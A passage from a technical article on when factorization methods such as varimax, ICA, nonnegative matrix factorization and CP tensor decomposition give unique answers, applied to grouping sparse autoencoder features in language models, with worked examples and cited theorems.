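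Rohe and Zeng's method avoids some of this difficulty by centring the matrix first and rotating the context loadings. Nonnegative loadings have positive averages, so the loading vectors of two components generally aren't perpendicular, even if the components occur independently. Subtracting the averages makes independent components nearly perpendicular, and a final step can add the averages back. The feature loadings, the rows of Rᵀ S Vᵀ, can then overlap freely.

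With enough data, this recovers the context loadings, up to order and sign, if they are independent and each component's loadings have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3.

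For example, suppose A and B each occur in ten of 100 contexts and occur together in one, as independence predicts. PCA again returns their sum and difference. The kurtosis is about 8.1 for A and B but only 5.6 for these mixtures, so varimax recovers A and B with their exact feature loadings. If A and B instead each occur in 50 contexts and overlap in 25, they are still independent, but their kurtosis is 1 and that of the mixtures is 2, so varimax returns the mixtures. Pooling over long contexts could cause this problem by making components look less sparse.

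Independence is probably the harder condition to meet. Legal and formal language often occur together, for instance, while French and German usually don't. Rohe and Zeng discuss two cases in which independence is impossible. If each context belongs to exactly one group, being in one group rules out the others, and the method works only without centring. If the loadings are shares that add up to one, as in standard topic models, a larger share for one component leaves less for the rest. They address this by letting the overall amount of activity vary between documents in a particular way. An SAE that allows a fixed number of active features per token might create a similar dependence, because the active features of one component leave fewer places for those of the others.

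The guarantee also concerns matrices that grow without limit, and it requires the typical number of nonzero entries per row to grow at least as fast as the 11.1th power of the logarithm of the number of rows. For 10,000 contexts that power is about 50 billion, so the theorem offers no useful error estimate for a real activation record. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference"*, study varimax as loadings become closer to Gaussian or components become more numerous. They find conditions under which it works and others under which it fails, but the exact boundary between them is still unknown.

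The method can work well on large, sparse data. Rohe and Zeng applied it to 300,000 *New York Times* articles, with a column for each of 102,660 words and a 1 wherever an article contained the word. This closely resembles an on/off record of SAE features, with articles as contexts and words as features. They computed 50 components, discarded 12 that a few unusual articles dominated, and kept the leading eight of the rest. Plots of those eight showed clear streaks, which varimax lined up with the axes. The 50 components and their rotation took about two minutes to compute on a laptop. Centring would normally turn the zeros into nonzero values, but their software needs little memory because it never builds the centred matrix. The same plots would be a quick test for SAE records, since a round cloud would mean that no rotation is very reliable.

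An oblique rotation abandons the right angles. It replaces R with any invertible matrix M:

U S Vᵀ = (U S M⁻¹)(M Vᵀ)

This can return A and B exactly in the small example, but it allows many more answers, so the result depends more on the choice of criterion. Sparsity in the feature loadings does not single out A and B, because three directions in the plane contain a zero: A, B and A minus B. Any two of them reproduce the matrix perfectly, with the same number of zeros in their feature loadings. Sparsity in the context loadings does favor A and B, which together have two zeros there, while either of the other pairs has only one. Forbidding negative loadings would also select A and B, by ruling out A minus B.

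### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) first whitens the data, rescaling the principal components so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. It then rotates them to make their values as non-Gaussian as possible. Varimax does nearly the same thing, using fourth powers to measure non-Gaussianity.

According to Barez and colleagues, classical ICA recovers the true components only if they are independent and non-Gaussian, and there are as many of them as dimensions. The last condition is a serious problem for raw activation vectors, which probably contain many more concepts than dimensions. Although the components of SAE records must still be independent, the limit on their number should matter less, because the aim is to find far fewer components than features, and PCA can first reduce the data to that number of dimensions.

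Earlier work found that independent component analysis (ICA) had no advantage over SAEs. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that this was partly because standard software often failed to converge on language model activations. They scaled each activation vector to length one, which reduced the influence of outliers, and accepted a result once most of the components had stabilized. They then fitted ICA to a million activation vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B.

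ICA consistently beat PCA in sparse probing, a test of how well a few directions can identify a concept, and was competitive with public SAEs. ICA starts from whitened principal components and rotates them, so much of its advantage over PCA probably comes from the rotation. This is some of the best evidence that SVD can find a useful space but give poor directions within it.

Many of the ICA components were also interpretable. Liu and Han examined 50 from each model and labeled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. Another expert then tested each label by writing prompts that should or should not activate the component, and judged 121 labels supported and six partly supported. Some components responded to context rather than to a single word. One in GPT-2 Small was active around "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in one sentence, but stayed near zero in another about studying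 at a library.

These components still have positive and negative sides. One responds to the word "after" with values around −22, and the labels describe only the dominant side of each component. The tests also used raw activation vectors, and no published work appears to have tried ICA or varimax on records of SAE features.

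## When nonnegative matrix factorization has one answer

In the small example used to test SVD, forbidding negative loadings was enough to single out components A and B, but this doesn't work for every matrix. A nonnegative factorization is essentially unique if every other nonnegative factorization of the matrix with the same number of components contains the same components, apart from their order and scale. Scale doesn't matter because doubling a component's context loadings and halving its feature loadings leaves its contribution unchanged. Without essential uniqueness, two researchers could fit the same record perfectly but report different groups of features, and they couldn't use the fit to choose between them.

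### Why nonnegativity alone is usually not enough

Keep the feature loadings of A and B at (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), but let both components occur in every context, with context loadings (2, 1, 1) for A and (1, 2, 1) for B:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Context 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Context 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The third row is one third of the sum of the first two, so the first two rows can serve as the components:

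X = (1, 0, ⅓) ∘ (2, 3, 1) + (0, 1, ⅓) ∘ (1, 3, 2)

This fit is also perfect and has no negative loadings, but each new component is a mixture of A and B.

There are infinitely many other answers. Each row is a mixture of A and B, and A's share is ⅔ in context 1, ⅓ in context 2 and ½ in context 3. Any two components can produce all three rows if A's share is between ⅔ and 1 in one component and between 0 and ⅓ in the other. A share above 1 or below 0 would make a feature loading negative. In the original example, context 1 contained only A and context 2 only B, so A's shares in those rows were already 1 and 0, and no other pair of components could produce them.

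The same picture applies with more components. All the nonnegative combinations of a set of vectors form a cone. The components' feature loadings must generate a cone that contains every row of X and fits inside the nonnegative orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) describes a one-to-one correspondence between factorizations and cones of this kind, so any other cone with the same number of edges that fits between the data and the orthant gives another answer. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain in their survey *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* that uniqueness becomes likely when the data spread out far enough to leave little room between them and the orthant.

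*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) shows that a factorization with two components is unique exactly when each component occurs in some context without the other and has some feature that the other lacks. No equally simple test exists for three or more components.

Most of the theory also assumes that the number of components equals the rank of X. Any two factorizations are then linked by an invertible matrix Q, as they were by a rotation for SVD, and uniqueness depends on which choices of Q keep all the loadings nonnegative. With more components than the rank, such a Q may not exist. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives a 4 × 4 matrix of rank 3 with two four-component factorizations that no Q connects.

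### Anchors

The best-known condition for uniqueness is separability, which David Donoho and Victoria Stodden introduced in 2003. It requires every component to have an anchor, a row in which only that component is present. An anchor can be a context in which only that component is active or a feature that belongs only to that component. If every component has both kinds of anchor, the factorization is essentially unique.

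This two-sided condition leaves a visible trace in the data. Take one anchor context and one anchor feature for each component, and look only at those rows and columns. The resulting square table has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the original example, contexts 1 and 2 and features 1 and 3 give such a table:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context 1 | 1 | 0 |
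| Context 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the changed example, the same cells hold 2, 1, 1 and 2. The converse is also true if X has an exact factorization with r components. An r × r diagonal table then proves that the anchors exist, because two square nonnegative matrices can multiply to give a diagonal matrix with a positive diagonal only if each has a single nonzero entry in every row and column. In *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering*, Wang and Yuan (2026) have since proved a uniqueness condition for nonnegative arrays with any number of axes, which goes beyond Kruskal's theorem for tensors. For matrices, it reduces to exactly this two-sided separability.

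SAE records are so sparse that it is probably easy to find large diagonal tables in them, for instance from 100 features that each fire in a different one of 100 contexts. But such a table can show that the factorization is unique only if 100 components also reproduce the rest of the record exactly.

Anchors on only one axis aren't enough for plain NMF. In the changed example, A and B have anchor features but no anchor contexts. The alternative components, the mixtures (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2), have anchor contexts but no anchor features. A researcher who assumes anchor features will get A and B, and one who assumes anchor contexts will get the mixtures. The data fit both assumptions perfectly, so the researcher has to choose between them using knowledge about the model. For language models, anchor features seem the safer assumption. They require each component to have at least one feature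 that fires only when that component is active, which is plausible in a large dictionary of specific features. An anchor context would have to be a text with only one active component, but most texts have a language, a topic and a format at once.

Assuming anchor features also makes the factorization much easier to compute. Only one component contributes to an anchor feature's column, so that column is a scaled copy of the component's context loadings. Every other column is a nonnegative combination of the anchor columns. To find the anchors, the successive projection algorithm scales each column to sum to one, then repeatedly picks the longest column and removes its direction from all the others. In the changed example, features 1 and 3 tie for longest. If the algorithm picks feature 1, what remains of feature 2 is half as long as what remains of feature 3, so it picks feature 3 next and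 has found both anchors. Fu and colleagues warn that a wrong early pick affects all later ones. Vu Thanh's thesis, *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), adds that the algorithm tolerates noise but not outliers.

Short texts give noisy rows, so it can help to count how often each pair of words occurs together across the whole collection. *Learning Topic Models* (2012) finds anchor words from a matrix of these counts, then uses the anchor words to recover the topics. The same steps could work on ZᵀZ, the matrix of feature co-activations, though there seem to be no published trials.

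Stephen Vavasis proved that exact NMF without anchors is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix and the number of components. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm for cases where the number of components r is small. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, it takes roughly (nm) to the power r²2^r steps. The exponent is 800 for five components, so the algorithm is useful only in theory. If the component vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the exponent falls to about r², or 25 for five components. The paper also proves that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to r, unless a standard logic problem called 3-SAT is much easier than computer scientists believe. But if one factor is separable,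 an algorithm can find the factorization in time polynomial in n, m and r. Even when a matrix has only one correct factorization, finding it may be very hard.

### Components that never occur alone

The sufficiently scattered condition allows every context to be a mixture, as long as the mixtures vary enough. It compares the cone generated by the rows of W, the context loadings, with a round cone that contains every vector x satisfying

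x₁ + … + x_r ≥ √(r − 1) · √(x₁² + … + x_r²)

The round cone sits inside the nonnegative orthant and touches each of its faces. The sufficiently scattered condition requires the rows of W to generate a cone that contains the round one. A second, more technical part of the condition rules out cones that contain it so narrowly that a rotated copy of the orthant would fit around the rows equally well. Separability is the special case in which the rows generate the whole orthant. Kejun Huang and colleagues proved that the factorization is essentially unique if both the context loadings and the feature loadings are sufficiently scattered.

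An earlier example from Laurberg and colleagues shows how much mixing this allows. It has three components and six contexts, whose loadings are the six orderings of (1, α, 0), where α is between 0 and 1. Each context therefore has one main component, one weaker component of strength α, and one that is absent. The feature loadings follow the same pattern, so no context or feature belongs to a single component. The factorization is still unique when α is 0.1 or 0.3, but not when it is 0.5 or 0.7.

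Geometry explains why the boundary is at α = ½. Scale each row so that its loadings sum to one. The orthant then becomes a triangle, the round cone becomes the circle inscribed in it, and the six rows become the corners of a hexagon. The point on the circle nearest a corner of the triangle has a largest coordinate of ⅔. Along the hexagon's edge near that corner, the same coordinate is 1/(1 + α). The circle fits inside the hexagon without touching that edge only if 1/(1 + α) is greater than ⅔, which means that α must be less than ½.

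When α is above ½, the alternative factorization is very different from the original. Each component's new loading is two thirds of the sum of the other two components' original loadings, minus one third of its own original loading. With α = 0.7, the context (1, 0.7, 0) becomes about (0.13, 0.43, 1.13), so the component that was absent is now the strongest.

Part of the condition requires each of the r components to supply at least 2/r of the total loading in some context. This minimum share falls as the number of components grows, from two thirds for three components to 2% for 100.

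Having enough zeros is likely to be the greater difficulty. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) notes that each of the r components needs at least r − 1 zeros. With 100 components, each one must be absent from at least 99 contexts, and at least 99 features must have a loading of zero on it. Single tokens should meet this requirement easily, but pooling them into contexts can remove the zeros. If a component is active on 5% of tokens, independently, it is absent from only 0.6% of 100-token contexts. That is about 59 out of 10,000, fewer than the required 99, so the condition fails. Real activity comes in runs, which would leave more zeros than this, but pooling over longer contexts still makes the factorization less likely to be unique.

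Researchers disagree somewhat about how often real data are scattered enough. Fu and colleagues call the condition fairly mild, because random matrices with enough zeros nearly always satisfy it. Vu Thanh considers it unlikely that both factors will satisfy it in practice, because one of them is often dense. In satellite images, for example, most materials reflect some light at every wavelength. SAE records might be more likely than images to satisfy the condition if each group involves only a small share of the features, but nobody seems to have checked.

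### Why hierarchies have no single answer

Plain NMF can never uniquely recover a component that occurs only where another one does. Let w₁ and w₂ be the context loadings of two components and h₁ and h₂ their feature loadings, and suppose that component 2 occurs only in contexts that also contain component 1. Then for any small enough ε above zero,

w₁ ∘ h₁ + w₂ ∘ h₂ = (w₁ − εw₂) ∘ h₁ + w₂ ∘ (h₂ + εh₁)

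The right side moves a little of component 1 into component 2 by subtracting ε(w₂ ∘ h₁) from the first and adding it to the second. The total is unchanged, so the fit is still perfect. No loading becomes negative, because w₁ is positive wherever w₂ is.

Here is a record of four pieces of code, two in JavaScript and two in Python:

| | Code feature 1 | Code feature 2 | Python feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
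| JavaScript 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| JavaScript 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Python 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Python 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One description has a parent component for code and a child component for Python:

(1, 1, 1, 1) ∘ (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) ∘ (0, 0, 1)

Setting ε to 1 gives two separate groups:

(1, 1, 0, 0) ∘ (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) ∘ (1, 1, 1)

The parent now covers only non-Python code, and the Python component now includes the general code features. This is similar to feature absorption, in which a "starts with S" feature stops firing on "short". Every value of ε between 0 and 1 gives another perfect fit.

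According to Gillis and Rajkó, researchers have rediscovered this result several times. The result also applies to the other axis, where uniqueness fails if all of one component's features also belong to another component. Many concepts in language are nested this way, such as French legal writing within French, so the problem is probably common in SAE records.

A component active in every context is the extreme case, because it is a parent to all the others. Dense features could easily produce such a component, which is another reason to run the factorization both with and without them.

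A factorization can have more than one answer even when no component is nested in another. In an example from Laurberg and colleagues, each of three contexts contains a different pair of three components at equal strength. If each feature belongs to only one component, the three contexts can serve as the components instead. One more text can sometimes make the answer unique. In this example, adding a fourth context with loadings (3, 1, 1) makes the original answer unique.

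### Choosing an answer by volume

Minimum-volume NMF adds a rule for choosing among perfect fits. One version scales each component's feature loadings to sum to one, then minimizes det(WᵀW), the squared volume spanned by the context loadings. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) proved that this gives an essentially unique answer if the true feature loadings are sufficiently scattered and the context loadings are linearly independent. The context loadings don't need to contain zeros and can even be negative, so nested contexts no longer prevent a unique answer. A researcher can also swap the axes and minimize the volume of the feature loadings instead.

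The choice of axis can decide the answer, as the code example shows:

| | Code as parent, Python as child | Two separate groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared volume of context loadings | 16 | 144 |
| Squared volume of feature loadings | 128 | 32 |

Minimizing the volume of the context loadings selects the hierarchy, in which both components have anchor features, while minimizing the volume of the feature loadings selects the separate groups, in which both have anchor contexts. The theorem holds in both cases, but under different assumptions about the true components. Minimizing the volume of the context loadings is therefore the better choice for someone who expects nested groups.

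Some evidence from text suggests that uniqueness helps in practice. Fu and colleagues' survey compares the five topics that each of two methods found in 1,683 news articles. The standard topic model LDA, which has no known uniqueness guarantee, spread words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics. A method with a guarantee found separate topics for the scandal, a strike at General Motors, a space shuttle mission, a basketball final and a school shooting. This is encouraging because a table of words and documents resembles a table of features and contexts. But it is only one example, and the methods differ in more than their guarantees.

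Noise makes the theory much weaker. For plain NMF, Laurberg and colleagues proved that if the noiseless factorization is unique, small enough noise changes the best-fitting loadings only slightly. The theorem gives no threshold for the noise. They also tested two kinds of error on pictures made by adding images of a man, a dog and the sun. With random noise, the error in the recovered images grew slowly. This slow growth did not hold when overlapping pixels were counted once instead of added together. On/off pooling of features introduces the same kind of error.

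Whether minimum-volume NMF is robust to noise was an open question until Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) showed in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* that it is robust under a stronger scattering condition. The ordinary condition isn't enough because, for some datasets, even tiny noise can move the minimum-volume answer far from the truth. The stronger condition widens the round cone by replacing √(r − 1) in its formula with a smaller number p, and it becomes separability when p = 1.

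Under this condition, the error in the recovered components is at most proportional to the square root of the noise. But the permitted noise shrinks as 1/r^4.5, where r is the number of components, and r^4.5 is a billion for 100 components. Close to separability, the factor is only r^1.5, or 1,000, and one part of the error is proportional to the noise while another depends on the distance from separability. These are worst-case bounds with unspecified constants, so real performance may be much better. However, the theorem applies only if the error on every data point is within its limit, so one badly fitted context could put a real record outside its scope.

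Researchers can also maximize the volume of the other factor. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to minimizing the first factor's volume when the fit is exact, and that it gives a unique answer under the same condition. The two methods behave differently when the data are noisy. Vu Thanh found that maximizing volume encourages sparse loadings, and that weighting volume heavily enough leads to groups that don't overlap. Maximizing volume would therefore be a poor choice for features that belong to several groups.

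### Choosing an answer by sparsity

Sparsity constraints are a more familiar way to choose, but the researcher must still decide which axis to favour. In the code example, the hierarchy has six nonzero context loadings and three nonzero feature loadings, while the separate groups have four and five. Penalizing nonzero context loadings selects the separate groups, and penalizing nonzero feature loadings selects the hierarchy. Penalizing the total count doesn't choose between them, because both total nine. If the penalty uses the sizes of the loadings instead of counting them, the researcher must also fix the scale of each component, as SAE training fixes the length of each direction.

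Sparsity can guarantee uniqueness, given further assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a theorem about recovering features from activation vectors, a problem with the same mathematical form. The theorem assumes that each data point contains at most a fixed number of features, that features are strong enough on average when present, and that their directions are nearly at right angles. It does not require knowing the number of features in advance. The right-angle assumption is harder to accept for groups, because groups that share features can point in similar directions, such as A and B, which are only 60 degrees apart.

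Most of the known conditions for uniqueness are sufficient but not necessary, so a factorization can fail them and still be unique. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives the first necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness in semi-NMF, where only one factor must be nonnegative.

### When only some of the loadings are fixed

A factorization that isn't unique as a whole may still have parts that are the same in every answer. Gillis and Rajkó prove that a component's feature loadings are fixed, up to scale, if two things are true:

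- The component has an anchor context.
- Among the features with zero loading on this component, the loadings of the other r − 1 components are linearly independent.

Swapping features and contexts gives the matching result for context loadings.

In the code example, both descriptions agree on the parent's features, (1, 1, 0), and the child's contexts, (0, 0, 1, 1), as the theorem guarantees. They differ only in the parent's contexts and the child's features. A researcher could therefore say which features make up the code group and which texts contain the Python group, without claiming to know whether the Python group includes the general code features. Gillis and Rajkó also show how to use loadings known to be fixed to prove that others are fixed too, and provide software that does this automatically.

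### What a researcher can check

Nearly all of these conditions concern the true loadings, which nobody knows in advance. A researcher can instead compute a factorization and test its loadings. Nested components are easy to find by comparing the zeros of each pair of components, and anchors are just as easy to find because each is a row with a single nonzero loading.

The full scattering condition is NP-hard to check, but Gillis and Luce give a quick test that every sufficiently scattered matrix must pass. For each component, the test checks whether some nonnegative weighted sum of the contexts has strength 0 on that component and strength 1 on every other. With 100 components, this means solving 100 systems of linear inequalities, which is practical. If the loadings fail the test, they aren't sufficiently scattered, but the factorization may still have only one answer.

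They ran the full check with the optimization program Gurobi. On random matrices with up to ten components, the check took 6.3 seconds or less on average. With 20 components, it often hit the five-minute limit, so it is probably too slow for hundreds. They also tested factorizations of five hyperspectral images, which record light at many wavelengths for every pixel. These factorizations had three to seven components, and each check took less than 15 seconds. Three passed, one failed the quick test, and one passed the quick test but failed the full check.

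When the fit is approximate, passing the test shows only that the computed product WHᵀ has no other factorization of the relevant kind. A different product might still fit the noisy data X equally well.

Running the fit many times from different starting points can reveal other solutions, though it can't prove there are none. Trying small changes to one solution is a weaker test. Gillis and Rajkó give an example in which every factorization close to a given one keeps the same first component, up to scale, but a more distant factorization fits perfectly without it.

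## When a third axis makes the factorization unique

The uniqueness conditions for NMF all require zeros in the right places. An array with three axes can have a unique CP decomposition without any zeros, even when negative loadings are allowed. The third axis could be token positions in templated prompts, or layers if the features match from one layer to the next.

### Kruskal's theorem

Joseph Kruskal proved the best-known condition in 1977, while working on a statistical model used in psychology. It depends on the k-rank of each axis, which is the largest k such that every set of k components has linearly independent loadings on that axis. For example, suppose three components have these feature loadings:

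(1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1)

No list is a multiple of another, so every pair is independent. But (1, 2, 1) is the sum of the other two, so the k-rank is 2. Changing (1, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 0) would lower the k-rank to 1, because (2, 2, 0) is twice (1, 1, 0). Every pair must be independent for the k-rank to reach 2, so one pair of proportional lists among 100 components is enough to make it 1.

Suppose an array has an exact CP decomposition with R components. Kruskal's theorem guarantees that this decomposition is essentially unique if

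k(contexts) + k(features) + k(layers) ≥ 2R + 2

For d axes, the k-ranks must add up to at least 2R + d − 1, according to Landsberg (2009), in *Kruskal's Theorem*. Subtracting one from each k-rank gives an equivalent condition:

(k₁ − 1) + … + (k_d − 1) ≥ 2R − 1

In this form, each axis contributes its k-rank minus 1, so an axis with a k-rank of 1 contributes nothing. No k-rank can exceed R, so the two axes of a matrix contribute at most 2R − 2, which is one less than the condition requires.

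In a record with thousands of contexts and features, 100 components can easily have linearly independent context loadings and linearly independent feature loadings. Those two axes then contribute 2R − 2, so the layers need to contribute only 1, which they do if no two components have proportional layer loadings. A researcher can check this by comparing all 4,950 pairs. In principle, two layers are enough.

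### Adding a layer to the small example

In one of the earlier examples, NMF had infinitely many answers. Component A had feature loadings (1, 1, 0) and context loadings (2, 1, 1), while B had feature loadings (0, 1, 1) and context loadings (1, 2, 1). Now suppose there are two layers, and that A has strengths (1, 1) in them while B has strengths (1, 2). Each cell below lists the activations of features 1, 2 and 3:

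| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 2 |
| Context 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 5, 4 |
| Context 3 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

The k-rank is 2 on every axis, so the total is 6, the minimum Kruskal's theorem requires for two components. The decomposition is therefore unique, even if negative loadings are allowed.

A method usually called Jennrich's algorithm finds it by comparing the layers. Every row of layer 1 is a mixture of A and B, and the matching row of layer 2 is the same mixture with B doubled. The linear map that turns layer 1 rows into layer 2 rows therefore leaves (1, 1, 0) unchanged and doubles (0, 1, 1). These are the map's eigenvectors, the directions it only stretches or shrinks, and no other mixture of A and B is one. With only one layer, (2, 3, 1) could serve as a component, but the map turns it into (2, 4, 2), which points in a different direction.

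A researcher can calculate the map without knowing A or B. Write the two layers as X₁ = W D₁ Hᵀ and X₂ = W D₂ Hᵀ, where W holds the context loadings, H holds the feature loadings, and the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold the strengths in each layer. The map is

M = H D₂ D₁⁻¹ H⁺

where H⁺ is a matrix for which H⁺H is the identity. Each column of H is then an eigenvector of M, and its eigenvalue is the component's strength in layer 2 divided by its strength in layer 1. If a component is absent from layer 1, the same method works with a weighted sum of several layers in place of X₁.

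Now suppose that A and B both have strengths (1, 2). Every activation doubles between the layers, so every direction is an eigenvector. The k-rank of the layer axis falls to 1, the total falls to 5, and all the answers from the one-layer record fit again. A third axis therefore helps only if the components change differently from each other along it.

Components that share a layer profile don't make the other components ambiguous. Rhodes (2013), in *A Concise Proof of Kruskal's Theorem on Tensor Decomposition*, shows that every component with its own layer profile is still unique if the context loadings are linearly independent and the feature loadings are too. For components that share a profile, the data determine only the space that their loadings span. If three of 100 components share a profile and the others each have their own, the other 97 are still unique.

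A third axis can also resolve hierarchies, which plain NMF can never do. In the earlier code example, the data couldn't show whether Python was a child of a general code component or a separate group that included the general code features. Suppose the general code features are active at both layers but the Python feature is active only at layer 2. Python texts then have activations (1, 1, 0) at layer 1 and (1, 1, 1) at layer 2. No single component can produce both rows, because its features must keep the same proportions at every layer. The parent-child description still fits, and its k-ranks of 2, 2 and 2 make it unique. This works only if parents and children have different layer profiles, and nobody seems to have measured how often they do in language models.

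### Below Kruskal's threshold

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Harm Derksen proved that the threshold can't be any lower, because some decompositions that miss it by one aren't unique. Other decompositions below the threshold are unique, and Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, give a condition that covers some of them. For three axes, it requires every set of s components, for every s from 2 to R, to satisfy

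rank(contexts) + rank(features) + rank(layers) ≥ 2s + 2

where each rank is the number of dimensions that the set's loadings span on that axis.

For example, suppose there are components for French, legal writing, French legal writing and code, and that the French legal component's feature loadings are the sum of the French and legal ones. If the context loadings are independent and there are three layers, the k-ranks of the context, feature and layer loadings are at most 4, 2 and 3. Their total is 9, one short of the 10 that Kruskal's theorem requires. But if every three components have independent layer loadings, the ordinary ranks for all four components are 4, 3 and 3, which total the required 10. The ranks for the French, legal and French legal components are 3, 2 and 3, which total the required 8. The remaining subsets also meet their required totals, so the decomposition is unique.

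Checking every set is impossible for large factorizations, since 100 components have about 10³⁰ subsets. Finding k-ranks can be just as slow. It is much easier to check that the context loadings are linearly independent, that the feature loadings are too, and that no two layer profiles are proportional.

This shortcut fails in the overcomplete case, where the number of components, R, exceeds the length of an axis. Kruskal's theorem sometimes still applies. With 50 prompts, thousands of features and 26 layers, the k-ranks can be as high as 50, R and 26, so the theorem can guarantee uniqueness for up to 74 components.

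Kruskal's theorem covers fewer components when two axes are short. For n contexts, n features and four layers, it covers at most n + 1. *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Koiran, 2024) proves uniqueness for tensors of this size with up to 4n/3 components, for almost all choices of loadings. If n is 300, the limit rises from 301 to 400. Koiran's proof also gives an efficient algorithm, while no efficient algorithm is known for every case that Kruskal's theorem covers. A later algorithm by Kothari, Moitra and Wein needs at least 18 layers. With 18, it handles up to about 14n/9 components when n is large, and this limit approaches 2n as the number of layers grows. These results matter mainly for small experiments, because most SAE records have far more contexts and features than the number of components a researcher would want.

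### How noise affects the answer

Under Kruskal's theorem, two layer profiles count as different even if they are almost proportional, but with noisy data the size of the difference matters. Suppose noise changes the map between layers so that it adds 1% of B to A and 1% of A to B. If B doubles between the layers while A stays constant, the eigenvector for A becomes roughly A − 0.01B, which is still close to A. If B grows by only 1%, the eigenvector becomes A − 0.62B, with feature loadings of about (1, 0.38, −0.62).

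Aditya Bhaskara, Moses Charikar and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan proved a robust form of Kruskal's theorem in 2014. It replaces k-rank with a stricter count that requires loadings to be independent by a clear margin. Small errors in the array then cause only limited errors in the components. But the array errors it allows can be very small for large arrays, so the theorem is more useful as a warning about nearly proportional loadings than as an error estimate.

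Some algorithms have stronger guarantees for noisy arrays, but Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) note in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* that these require nearly orthogonal loadings. Groups that share features, such as A and B, may not meet this requirement.

### What nonnegativity still adds

Nonnegativity can make a decomposition unique when Kruskal's condition fails. If components A and B have proportional layer loadings, the array reduces to a matrix and the uniqueness conditions for NMF apply. Anchor contexts and anchor features for both components would then be enough to guarantee uniqueness, even though the layer loadings don't help distinguish A from B.

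A more basic benefit is that nonnegativity guarantees that a best approximation exists. SVD always gives a best approximation of a matrix, but an array with three axes may not have one. Consider this array of two contexts, two features and two layers:

| | Layer 1, feature 1 | Layer 1, feature 2 | Layer 2, feature 1 | Layer 2, feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
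| Context 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Its rank is 3, so two components can't reproduce it exactly. But they can come as close as anyone likes:

n (1, 1/n) ∘ (1, 1/n) ∘ (1, 1/n) − n (1, 0) ∘ (1, 0) ∘ (1, 0)

This expression gives the correct value for all three 1s and for the 0 in the first cell. Three of the remaining cells contain 1/n instead of 0, and the last contains 1/n². The total squared error is about 0.0003 when n is 100 and 0.000003 when n is 1,000. A larger n always gives a better fit, so no value of n is best. As n increases, the two components grow without limit and become almost exact opposites, which makes them useless as descriptions of feature groups.

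Lim and Comon (2009), in *Nonnegative Approximations of Nonnegative Tensors*, point out that for some array sizes, an array with random entries has a positive probability of having no best fit. They also prove that a best fit always exists when all the loadings must be nonnegative. Nonnegative components can't cancel, so the entries of their sum total at least as much as those of the largest component. If a component grows too large, the sum overshoots the data and the error increases. The search can therefore ignore components above a certain size, and within that limit a best fit always exists. The result holds for squared error and for any other norm. It confirmed a conjecture by Richard Harshman, who knew that Rasmus Bro had never seen runaway components when fitting nonnegative models to chemical data.

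Meeting Kruskal's condition also rules out one version of this problem. *Border Rank=Rank for Kruskal Tensors and a Kruskal's Theorem for Skew Decompositions* (Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz, 2026) proves that if an array has R components that meet the condition, no sum of fewer than R components can approximate it arbitrarily well. The three components in the array above fall far short of the condition because their k-rank is 1 on every axis.

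The best nonnegative approximation is also almost always unique. Qi, Comon and Lim (2014) prove in *Uniqueness of Nonnegative Tensor Approximations* that a random array has zero probability of being an exception. But this result concerns the approximating array, which might still split into components in several ways. Qi, Comon and Lim (2016) show in *Semialgebraic Geometry of Nonnegative Tensor Rank* that the components are also unique, outside rare exceptions, if there are at most three of them.

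For larger numbers of components, their result requires the best approximation to lie away from the boundary of the set of arrays that R nonnegative components can produce. Sparse components probably lie on this boundary, because making a zero loading slightly negative would usually produce an array outside the set. A researcher with an SAE record would therefore do better to check the fitted loadings against Kruskal's condition. As with NMF, passing would show that the fitted array has only one decomposition, but another array could still fit the data about as well.

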